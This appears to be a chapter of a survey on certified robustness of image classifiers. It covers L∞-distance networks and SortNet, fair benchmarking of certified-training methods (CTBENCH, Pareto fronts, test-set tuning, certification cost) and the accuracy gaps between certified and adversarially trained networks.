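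### Networks for L∞ changes

Orthogonal matrices preserve L2 distances but not L∞ distances. To keep an ordinary layer's L∞ constant at 1, the absolute weights into each neuron must add up to at most 1, which severely limits what the network can compute. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, showed how severe the limit is for logical functions such as OR, which is 1 if any of d binary inputs is 1. Any two different binary inputs are at L∞ distance 1, so a classifier with radius 1/2 exists. Yet for each such function there is a set of inputs on which no ordinary network with this constraint on its weights can certify a radius above 1/(2d), which is 0.0006 for 784 pixels.

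The maximum of the inputs computes OR and has an L∞ constant of 1, so the remedy is to build neurons around maxima. In an L∞-distance network, the design of Zhang, Cai and colleagues, each neuron computes

‖x − w‖∞ + b

Here w is a list of trained values and b is a constant. For x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) and w = (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), the absolute differences are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, so the neuron outputs 0.5 + b. If no input moves by more than ε, the largest difference cannot move by more than ε. This holds in every layer, so no logit moves by more than ε. The top logit may fall by ε while another rises by ε, so the certified radius is half the margin between the top two logits. Certifying a radius of 8/255 requires a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063.

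SortNet extends this design. Each neuron sorts its inputs, after adding constants and applying an activation, and takes a weighted sum of the sorted list. The absolute weights again add up to at most 1, which keeps the constant at 1. Sorting is slow, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ:

1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², …

A neuron with these weights outputs the average value of a neuron that drops each input with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. For inputs 0.5 and 0.2 with ρ = 0.3, the weighted sum is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.392. With random dropping, the maximum is 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0.2 with probability 0.21, which gives the same average. Training can therefore drop inputs at random and take the maximum instead of sorting. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 13 to 14 seconds.

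The next table sets both designs beside the best certified accuracy already given for ordinary ReLU networks.

| Dataset and L∞ radius | L∞-distance network | SortNet | Best ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | – | 56.94% | 65.20% (AD-CERT) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.42% | 40.39% | 35.85% (AD-CERT) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 16.31% | 18.18% | 28.19% (AD-CERT) |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | – | 9.54% | 14.12% (CC-DIST) |

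SortNet leads only at the large radius, probably because its limit on the rate of change is the same for every radius. Mixed losses can restrict the network less at small radii and rely more on branch and bound. For Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, both designs also add two ordinary layers at the end, which the certifier handles with interval bounds.

### Scores under different norms

The highest certified accuracies from the comparisons above, for the classifiers in this family of designs, are:

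| Classifier | Dataset | Allowed change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | ImageNet | L2, 1 | 52.4% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | L2, 1 | 22.4% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 57.02% |
| LipNeXt, extra generated images | CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt, extra generated images | CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% |
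| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 40.39% |

The two ImageNet rows use the same norm and radius, and smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the other method. But its certificates hold only with high probability, and each one requires thousands of runs of two large pretrained networks.

The CIFAR-10 rows cannot be ranked together. LipNeXt's 81.7% is about twice SortNet's 40.39%, but the two scores cover very different changes. An L∞ change of 8/255 can move all 3,072 pixel values at once, which gives it an L2 size of

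(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

An L2 certificate covers all these changes only if its radius exceeds 1.74, about 12 times LipNeXt's 36/255. An L2 radius of 36/255 guarantees safety only against L∞ changes of up to 0.65/255, which is less than one step in pixel value.

SortNet's L∞ certificate at 8/255 does not imply an L2 certificate at 36/255 either, because an L2 change of that size can change a single pixel value by 36/255. The L∞ certificate guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255.

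Conversion allows a valid comparison in one direction, from L2 to L∞, but it greatly lowers the converted score. The smoothed classifier with a per-image σ certifies 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images at L2 radius 1.75, so it is certified on at least that share against L∞ changes of 8/255. SortNet's 40.39% is far higher, but most of the volume that the smoothed classifier's certificates cover lies outside the L∞ region and does not count in this comparison.

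## Comparing certified-training methods fairly

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the published certified accuracy is 52.85% for a 2021 version of IBP and 63.24% for the 2023 method MTL-IBP. Such a difference can come from a better training method, more careful tuning or a certifier that runs for longer. Papers seldom separated these causes. Retraining and certifying every older method takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually copied scores from earlier papers, even when the certifiers and time limits differed.

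The choice of certifier strongly affects the results of some methods. Kaulen and colleagues trained a network with the published MTL-IBP settings for 2/255, and CROWN, which does no branching, certified 50.09% of the test images. De Palma and colleagues had reported 63.24% for the same settings with branch and bound. At 8/255 the two figures were much closer, at 32.33% and 35.44%. IBP-trained networks gain only about two percentage points from a stronger certifier, so an outdated certifier explains little of IBP's lower certified accuracy at 2/255.

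### One code base and one certifier

Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to remove such differences. They implemented IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP in one codebase and trained the same CNN7 architecture with each. They certified every network the same way, using IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, then MN-BaB on the remaining images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each method they searched over settings such as the training radius, the strength of an L1 penalty on the weights and the balance between clean and robust loss.

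They also corrected the two batch-normalisation faults in earlier code. One, using different statistics for the clean and robust losses, had prevented developers from training properly on a mixture of the two. After this fix, giving the clean loss up to 30% of the weight could considerably raise both clean and certified accuracy at small radii.

The table sets the CTBENCH results for three methods beside the originally published ones. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

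| Dataset and radius | Method | Published | CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.84% / 97.95% | 98.87% / 98.26% |
| | SABR | 99.23% / 98.22% | 99.08% / 98.40% |
| | MTL-IBP | 99.25% / 98.38% | 99.18% / 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.67% / 93.10% | 98.54% / 93.80% |
| | SABR | 98.75% / 93.40% | 98.66% / 93.68% |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.80% / 93.62% | 98.74% / 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% |
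| | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 52.71% / 35.34% |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

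In all five settings, IBP's certified accuracy rose more than MTL-IBP's, so MTL-IBP's lead shrank. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the lead fell from 10.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and on Tiny ImageNet from 8.2 to 7.9. At the large radii, the remaining lead was only 0.10 points on MNIST at 0.3 and 0.13 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Even those small leads may be due to chance. Over three training runs on MNIST at 0.3, IBP and MTL-IBP both averaged 93.82%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they averaged 34.99% and 35.23%, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18 points. IBP's average at 8/255 is practically the same as its published score, so the new code and tuning did not help it there. At 2/255 the averages were 55.32% and 64.00%, a difference far too large to come from variation between runs.

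Some of the improvement came from the code rather than the settings. Mao and colleagues trained a smaller, five-layer MNIST network with the same settings in CTBENCH and in De Palma and colleagues' program. Certified accuracy was higher in CTBENCH by 11.1 percentage points for IBP, 1.8 for SABR and 1.0 for MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues had chosen the settings for the larger CNN7 network in CTBENCH, which may have favoured CTBENCH.

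The table also shows a trade-off that shared code cannot resolve. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the CTBENCH networks for SABR and MTL-IBP have higher certified accuracy than the published ones, but their clean accuracy is more than a point lower. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. Someone who cares more about clean accuracy might prefer the published networks, so these results do not show that CTBENCH found better versions of the two methods.

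### Comparing fronts instead of single networks

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on at least one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front. Six CIFAR-10 networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained for 2/255 make a small example.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 83.10% | 60.03% |
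| SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54% | 62.82% |
| SABR | 79.90% | 64.49% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.10% | 64.61% |

The second SABR network dominates the MTL-IBP network below it, which has lower clean and certified accuracy. Without that MTL-IBP network, the remaining five form the Pareto front, because every gain in clean accuracy among them comes with a loss of certified accuracy. The second SABR network also dominates both SABR results for this radius in the CTBENCH table.

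In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) had already proposed comparing methods along a curve. They varied κ, the weight on the clean loss in IBP training, and plotted clean accuracy against the average certified radius. With κ tuned, IBP performed about as well as SABR. But they certified all the networks with interval bounds, which fail to certify most of the images that MN-BaB can certify for a SABR network at 2/255, so their result does not show how the two methods compare under a strong certifier.

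Kaulen and colleagues searched for the whole front of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, and used a strong certifier at the end. For each method and radius, they ran an automatic search three times, with 100 trials per run. In each trial, the program trained a CNN7 with one combination of settings and scored it with fast certifiers (intervals, CROWN-IBP and CROWN). A statistical model then predicted both accuracies for untried settings, and the program next tried those with the largest expected gain in the area under the front.

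Suppose the front consists of one network with 82% clean and 62% certified accuracy and another with 79% and 64%. A new network with 81% and 63.5% would add a rectangle 2 points wide and 1.5 points high. A network with 80% and 61% would add nothing, because the first network dominates it.

The search ignored networks below minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified at 2/255, to avoid using trials on extreme trade-offs. α,β-CROWN then certified the networks on the front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Where several networks had nearly the same accuracies, it certified only one.

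### What the fronts show

At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front of the four methods tested. SABR is ahead at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's highest certified accuracy is only slightly above SABR's (64.61% against 64.49%). The gap is larger on Tiny ImageNet (30.67% against 28.86%), where SABR has the higher maximum clean accuracy (42.27% against 39.80%).

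The older methods also improved. CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in CTBENCH, but it still fell well short of SABR and MTL-IBP. IBP's highest certified accuracy was 55.99%, the same as in CTBENCH. Better tuning therefore does not fully explain the newer methods' advantage at this radius.

At 8/255, the combined front includes networks from all four methods. The next table gives clean and certified accuracy for networks at both ends and in the middle of each method's front.

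| Method | Highest clean accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 56.87% / 32.83% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 55.11% / 33.77% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 58.12% / 31.55% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 55.03% / 34.72% | 51.87% / 35.74% |

IBP and CROWN-IBP do best at high clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP do best at high certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 0.39 points above IBP's, less than the half point Kaulen and colleagues require to call an improvement significant. IBP did better than in earlier work partly because the search kept more weight on the clean loss. Later papers had dropped the gradual shift from clean to certified loss as unnecessary.

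Better tuning also changes how MTL-IBP compares with newer methods. On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 28.19% was slightly higher than that of the CTBENCH version of MTL-IBP. The better-tuned MTL-IBP network reaches 30.67%, with almost the same clean accuracy as AD-CERT. AD-CERT might also improve if it were tuned with the same search.

Different code probably does not explain the gains, because Kaulen and colleagues got results close to the published ones when they trained with the published settings in their own code. Finding a good front also does not always require a search over every setting. Kaulen and colleagues tried a narrower search that kept De Palma and colleagues' settings for MTL-IBP and varied only α, over 20 values. In evaluations with CROWN, the full search did better than the narrower one at 2/255 but only about as well at 8/255.

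The search's limits may have affected the ranking. It capped SABR's λ, the relative size of the small box, at 0.5, although the best SABR network in CTBENCH at 8/255 used 0.7. The most certifiable SABR network it found at that radius used the maximum of 0.5, so a wider range might have improved SABR's front.

The fast certifiers used during the search also predicted the final scores poorly in one case. Over the ten MTL-IBP networks on the front at 2/255, the rank correlation between CROWN's scores and the final scores was only 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. At 8/255 it was 0.98. The search may therefore have rejected MTL-IBP networks that branch and bound would have certified well at 2/255.

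Luck also affects which settings reach a front, because each trial trained only one network. Kaulen and colleagues later retrained the CIFAR-10 networks on the 2/255 fronts with three random seeds each. When the results were averaged, some settings dominated others, so the settings no longer formed a front. Some had made the original fronts only because of a lucky run, and unlucky runs had probably kept other good settings off them.

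### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field commonly choose the settings that score best on the test images and then report that same score. This favours settings that happen to suit those images. Suppose 100 settings all produce networks with a true certified accuracy of 64%, and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of the 100 scores will average about 64.75%, but the chosen network will certify only 64% of new images.

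When developers choose a method's settings by their scores on the test images, the certificates for those images remain valid, but it is wrong to treat the score as an estimate for new images from the same source. This practice can also distort rankings, because a method whose developers try more settings has more chances of a lucky score.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned settings on the test set for their main fronts, to keep them comparable with earlier work, but measured the effect of doing so on CIFAR-10. They repeated the search, this time choosing settings on a random fifth of the training images, and then certified the networks on the test set. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set dominated the new ones for every method, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. The group concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance. Some of the difference could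 also come from training on fewer images, if the final networks were trained without the held-out fifth.

### The cost of judging

Certifying a network can take longer than training it. In CTBENCH, training the MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 10 hours and certifying it took about 75. The search that produced the ten MTL-IBP networks on Kaulen and colleagues' Pareto front at that radius took 237 hours, and certifying them with α,β-CROWN took 1,311 hours, or about 47 seconds per image.

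A small number of images take most of this time. If 4% of the images take the full 1,000 seconds, they add 40 seconds to the average. Kaulen and colleagues therefore tried shorter time limits.

| Front | Hours at 1,000 seconds per image | Shorter limit | Hours at the shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,311 | 100 seconds | 208 |
| SABR, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1,585 | 100 seconds | 227 |
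| MTL-IBP, Tiny ImageNet | 208 | 250 seconds | 119 |
| SABR, Tiny ImageNet | 888 | 250 seconds | 445 |

Shortening the time limit for certification lowered certified accuracies slightly, but the fronts consisted of essentially the same networks. On CIFAR-10 it reduced computation six- to sevenfold, although the paper describes the saving as more than tenfold. Shortening the search affected the results more. Fifty trials per run usually approximated the fronts well, but some fronts still improved noticeably after 75. A group with little computing power should therefore shorten the time limit first. Long limits mainly help to raise reported scores, and Kaulen and colleagues would prefer training methods that produce networks that need little computation to certify.

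### A benchmark of hard cases

Kaulen also used MTL-IBP networks to build Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark for VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues report results from running α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of the benchmark's six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column shows the highest robust accuracy each network could have, calculated by adding the share of images that timed out to the certified accuracy.

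| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
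| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The first network has higher clean and certified accuracy than any network on the earlier MTL-IBP front for that radius, and its certified accuracy is also above AD-CERT's 65.20%. The earlier search evidently did not find the best networks that MTL-IBP can train.

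The benchmark takes ten images from each network: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the 60 tasks but 5% of the full 60,000 checks. The competition capped each benchmark at six hours, which allowed an average of at most six minutes per task.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved, out of 60 |
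|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |

SuperSimple, which does no splitting, found as many counterexamples as the two leading tools but produced no proofs. The leading tools' advantage on these networks comes from branch and bound.

Ladner and colleagues include Kaulen's argument that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training. The timeouts support this at 2/255. The wide CNN7's certified accuracy is almost six points below the ordinary one's, but the wide network could still be more robust, because α,β-CROWN left 1,433 of its images undecided. But at 8/255, even a perfect certifier could add at most 1.34 percentage points to either network's score, so any larger improvement has to come from training more robust networks.

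## What certified training costs in clean accuracy and accuracy under attack

A network trained for certification usually classifies fewer clean images correctly than an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. It often classifies fewer correctly under attack too. Three gaps measure the cost:

- The clean gap is the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network minus that of the network trained for certification.
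- The attack gap is the same difference in accuracy under attack.
- The proof gap is one network's accuracy under attack minus its own certified accuracy.

Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, the proof gap is an upper limit on the robustness that exists but that nobody has proved.

### Teachers and students

AD-CERT makes the gaps easy to measure because its adversarially trained teacher and certifiable student are both CNN7 networks. The table shows the results *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives for each pair.

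| Dataset and radius | Teacher: clean | Student: clean | Teacher: under attack | Student: under attack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
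| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The paper estimates, again from ten images, that every teacher's certified accuracy is about zero. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's accuracy is 9.46 percentage points lower than its teacher's on clean images and 4.02 points lower under attack, but its proof gap is 3.31 points, compared with about 72 for the teacher. At 8/255, the student's accuracy is 19.86 points lower on clean images and 5.30 points lower under attack, but its proof gap is only 0.85 points. On MNIST, the student loses almost no accuracy, and at radius 0.3 it is slightly more accurate under attack than its teacher.

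Adversarial training has already lowered the teacher's clean accuracy. With ordinary training, CNN7 classifies 91.27% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The teachers for 2/255 and 8/255 score 2.60 and 17.72 points lower, respectively. At the larger radius, robustness under attack and certification therefore each reduce clean accuracy by roughly the same amount. Adversarial training also lowers the clean accuracy of larger networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 models robust in the L∞ norm average 7.59 points below ordinary networks of the same architecture and 12.01 points below the best ordinary network.

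The student loses accuracy because of the interval bounds, not because it imitates a teacher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also describes students that learned only from the teacher's probabilities on attacked images, without the interval term. At 2/255, such a student had 88.64% clean accuracy and 73.62% under attack, about as good as its teacher. At 8/255, the student had 77.08% clean accuracy and 41.64% under attack, compared with 78.95% and 42.48% for its teacher, which was not the one in the table.

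*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* provides a second set of measurements, for the other distillation method, CC-DIST. The next table shows the gaps in percentage points between each student and its own teacher.

| Dataset and radius | Clean gap, AD-CERT | Clean gap, CC-DIST | Attack gap, AD-CERT | Attack gap, CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 9.46 | 6.68 | 4.02 | 2.55 |
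| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 19.86 | 23.03 | 5.30 | 4.82 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 6.72 | 3.40 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | – | 12.13 | – | 7.47 |

The gap in clean accuracy between a teacher and its student depends on both models. At 8/255, CC-DIST's student is more accurate than AD-CERT's (55.13% against 53.69%), but CC-DIST has the larger gap because its teacher is more accurate still, at 78.16%.

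The CC-DIST experiments also show that certifiers can sometimes prove adversarially trained networks robust on individual images. With up to 600 seconds per image, the certifier proved the Tiny ImageNet teacher robust on 17.4% of the first 500 test images, compared with 32.6% for the student. The figures for the two CIFAR-10 teachers were 1.2% and 0%.

### The 2023 comparison

The gaps used to be wider. In 2023, De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with four certified methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet: Wong and Kolter's bound, IBP, IBP with short warmup, and CROWN-IBP. Wong and Kolter's bound needed too much computation for Tiny ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and shows the best of the four certified methods in each row.

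| Dataset and allowed change | Adversarial training | Best certified method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞, 0.1 | 97.9% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, L∞, 0.3 | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, L∞, 0.4 | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, L2, 0.75 | 96.5% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 4/255 | 49.4% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 30.2% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% |

Certified training also gave lower clean accuracy throughout, by up to 2 points on MNIST, 25 on CIFAR-10 and 35 on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy under attack was up to 20 points lower.

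Certified training came out ahead under attack on MNIST in the L∞ norm and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues object that the methods in this comparison used different training schedules and optimisers, and that the adversarial training was weak. In their own experiments, adversarial training with ten PGD steps reached 40.14% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about ten points above its figure in the table, though on a different network. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore probably weak evidence about certified training. The MNIST result partly holds up. AD-CERT's student beats a better PGD-trained teacher at radius 0.3, but by less than a point, and a network trained with EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, does better than both.

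The 2023 study also tested what widens the gaps, using Wong and Kolter's bound to represent certified training. It used CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset of points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions. Each point is labelled by the sphere it lies on, and the class margin is the distance between the spheres.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues first varied the radius. On both datasets, the clean gap and the attack gap for L2 changes grew steadily as the radius increased.

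They then kept the radius fixed and varied the shape of the allowed set by letting an attacker change the input only along one of k random perpendicular directions. With more directions, one is more likely to point towards the nearest class boundary. Searching along k lines is easy, so this test needed no approximate attack. With the largest k, the gaps on the spheres reached 25 points in clean accuracy and 45 points in accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, they reached 15 and 5 points.

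Moving the spheres closer together had a similar effect. At the smallest margin, the clean gap was 30 points and the attack gap 35.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute all three results to unstable neurons, which are ReLUs that are on for some allowed inputs and off for others. The number of unstable neurons during training rose with the radius and the number of directions, and as the margin shrank. A boundary needs more bends if it must pass between close classes or stay far from every training point. More bends make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron loosens the relaxation. If the relaxed set reaches across the class boundary, training penalises the network for errors that no allowed input could cause.

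The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. The effect of the radius is also less regular for L∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, the attack gap for Wong and Kolter's bound was 4.9 points at 2/255, 10.3 at 4/255 and 7.7 at 8/255. The gap may have narrowed at 8/255 because the adversarial training there was weak.

Later methods have narrowed the gaps most at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the certified method that did best under attack in 2023 had a clean gap of about 17 points, compared with 9.46 for AD-CERT and 6.68 for CC-DIST. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack gap has fallen from as much as 20 points to about 2. The architectures differ, so not all of the improvement comes from better training methods. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the clean gap is still 20 points or more.

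### Tuning certified training for accuracy under attack

Developers usually choose the settings of certified training to maximise certified accuracy. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma and colleagues instead chose them to maximise accuracy under AutoAttack, to find out whether training on bounds could improve forms of adversarial training that need little compute.

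Adversarial training takes much less computation with a single gradient step per image than with PGD, but it can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly drops to almost zero while its accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. A single step finds an adversarial example only if the loss is nearly linear within the radius. Training can curve the loss so that the step lands on a harmless point while adversarial examples remain elsewhere within the radius.

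When an 18-layer residual network was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, the simplest single-step attack, its accuracy under PGD collapsed about halfway through training at a radius of 8/255. At 24/255, it fell to zero by the third epoch. N-FGSM, which adds noise before the step, prevents this collapse at small radii but not at large ones.

The researchers added interval bounds to the loss, using MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, and also tried a cheaper penalty of their own, called ForwAbs. It passes interval widths through the network with every weight replaced by its absolute value and every ReLU removed:

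d₁ = 2ε|W₁|·1 and d_k = |W_k|·d_(k−1)

Here 1 is a list of ones, and the penalty is the sum of the widths at the output. For Network A, whose margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, the penalty gives a width of 4, while ordinary intervals give 2. Computing it takes only one extra run of the network. With enough weight on the added term, all three methods prevented the collapse under FGSM at both radii.

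The next table compares methods on CNN7 with a longer training schedule. The first three numeric columns show accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. ForwAbs and Exp-IBP used N-FGSM for the attack part of their losses.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Clean accuracy at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 57.46% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 49.31% |
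| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 39.99% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 30.15% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 23.03% |
| IBP | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 23.51% |

Exp-IBP did better than five-step PGD at all three radii. At 8/255, its clean accuracy was 76.30%, close to the 77.07% of ten-step PGD. Its weight on the interval loss was so small (α = 0.005) that intervals certified none of the test images. Training on bounds can therefore help against attacks without producing certificates that are easy to compute.

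At 24/255, plain IBP training gave higher accuracy under attack than ten-step PGD training, and interval bounds proved almost all of that robustness. But a classifier that gives every image the same label would have a robust accuracy of 10%, and IBP's clean accuracy was 16 points lower than PGD's, so few users would choose the IBP network.

The benefits did not extend to harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the certified methods prevented catastrophic overfitting at large radii but lowered accuracy under attack at smaller ones. On CNN7 at 24/255, ten-step PGD reached 6.15%, ForwAbs 4.31% and IBP 3.78%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, N-FGSM alone never collapsed, but adding MTL-IBP made it collapse at 12/255.

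Depth was another obstacle. Before training, the average IBP loss at 24/255 was about 10,000 for a five-layer network, 870,000 for CNN7 and 2 × 10¹⁶ for the 18-layer network. With a shorter training schedule, Exp-IBP matched ten-step PGD on the five-layer network (15.26% against 15.28%) but was two percentage points behind on the 18-layer network.

The same study casts doubt on an apparent success for certified training in the CTBENCH results. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SABR and MTL-IBP reached 36.11% and 36.02% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 35.93% of PGD training. Even N-FGSM does better than all three in the table above. One difference is that Mao and colleagues used an L1 penalty in their adversarial training, whereas De Palma and colleagues used weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights and is more common in adversarial training.

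### More data and larger networks

Generated images have greatly improved adversarial training. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) tested whether such images also help networks with built-in limits on how fast their output can change with the input. They used up to ten million images from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. In each epoch, 70% of the images were generated and the rest were real.

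For L∞ changes of 8/255, the best SortNet reached 41.78% certified accuracy, up from the 40.39% its developers had reported. Its clean accuracy hardly changed, at 54.75%. An L∞-distance network improved more, from 34.00% to 37.53% certified accuracy and from 57.19% to 62.02% clean accuracy.

Generated training images helped most for networks that had overfitted. SortNet's developers used dropout to limit overfitting, which helped when the training images were all real but hurt when generated ones were added. Without dropout, SortNet's clean accuracy was 12.89 points higher on training images than on test images, and generated images raised its certified accuracy by up to 5.28 points.

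Generated images removed most of that difference between training and test accuracy, after which adding more images helped little. In the longest SortNet runs without dropout, certified accuracy was 41.76% with one million generated images and 41.78% with ten million. Longer training had the most consistent effect. Altstidl and colleagues also found that larger networks helped for L2 changes, but they did not try larger L∞ networks because of the computation required.

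Adversarial training has gained far more from scale. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at L∞ radius 8/255, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists 70.69% for a network that Wang and colleagues trained in 2023 with images from the same kind of diffusion model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places that network fifth on the leaderboard, so the current leader's accuracy is at least as high. At the same norm and radius, the highest certified accuracy among the networks discussed so far is SortNet's 41.78%, about 29 points below the 70.69% of Wang and colleagues' network.

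Most of the difference between the best accuracy under attack and the best certified accuracy disappears when both kinds of training use CNN7. At 8/255, AD-CERT's teacher has 41.99% accuracy under attack and its student has 35.84% certified accuracy, about six points lower. Moving from CNN7 to much larger networks with generated images added almost 29 points to the best accuracy under attack. SortNet with generated images has certified accuracy only six points higher than AD-CERT's student, and part of that gain comes from its different architecture. Making CNN7 wider did not help at this radius in the VNN-COMP benchmark. One reason certified training cannot simply use the networks at the top of RobustBench is that the IBP loss grows with depth.

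### Weak tools or simpler functions

Researchers disagree about whether better certifiers and optimisers could close the accuracy gaps between certified and adversarially trained networks. If the current tools cause the gaps, better ones should eventually eliminate them. Alternatively, provable robustness may itself require simpler functions, which fit the data less well.

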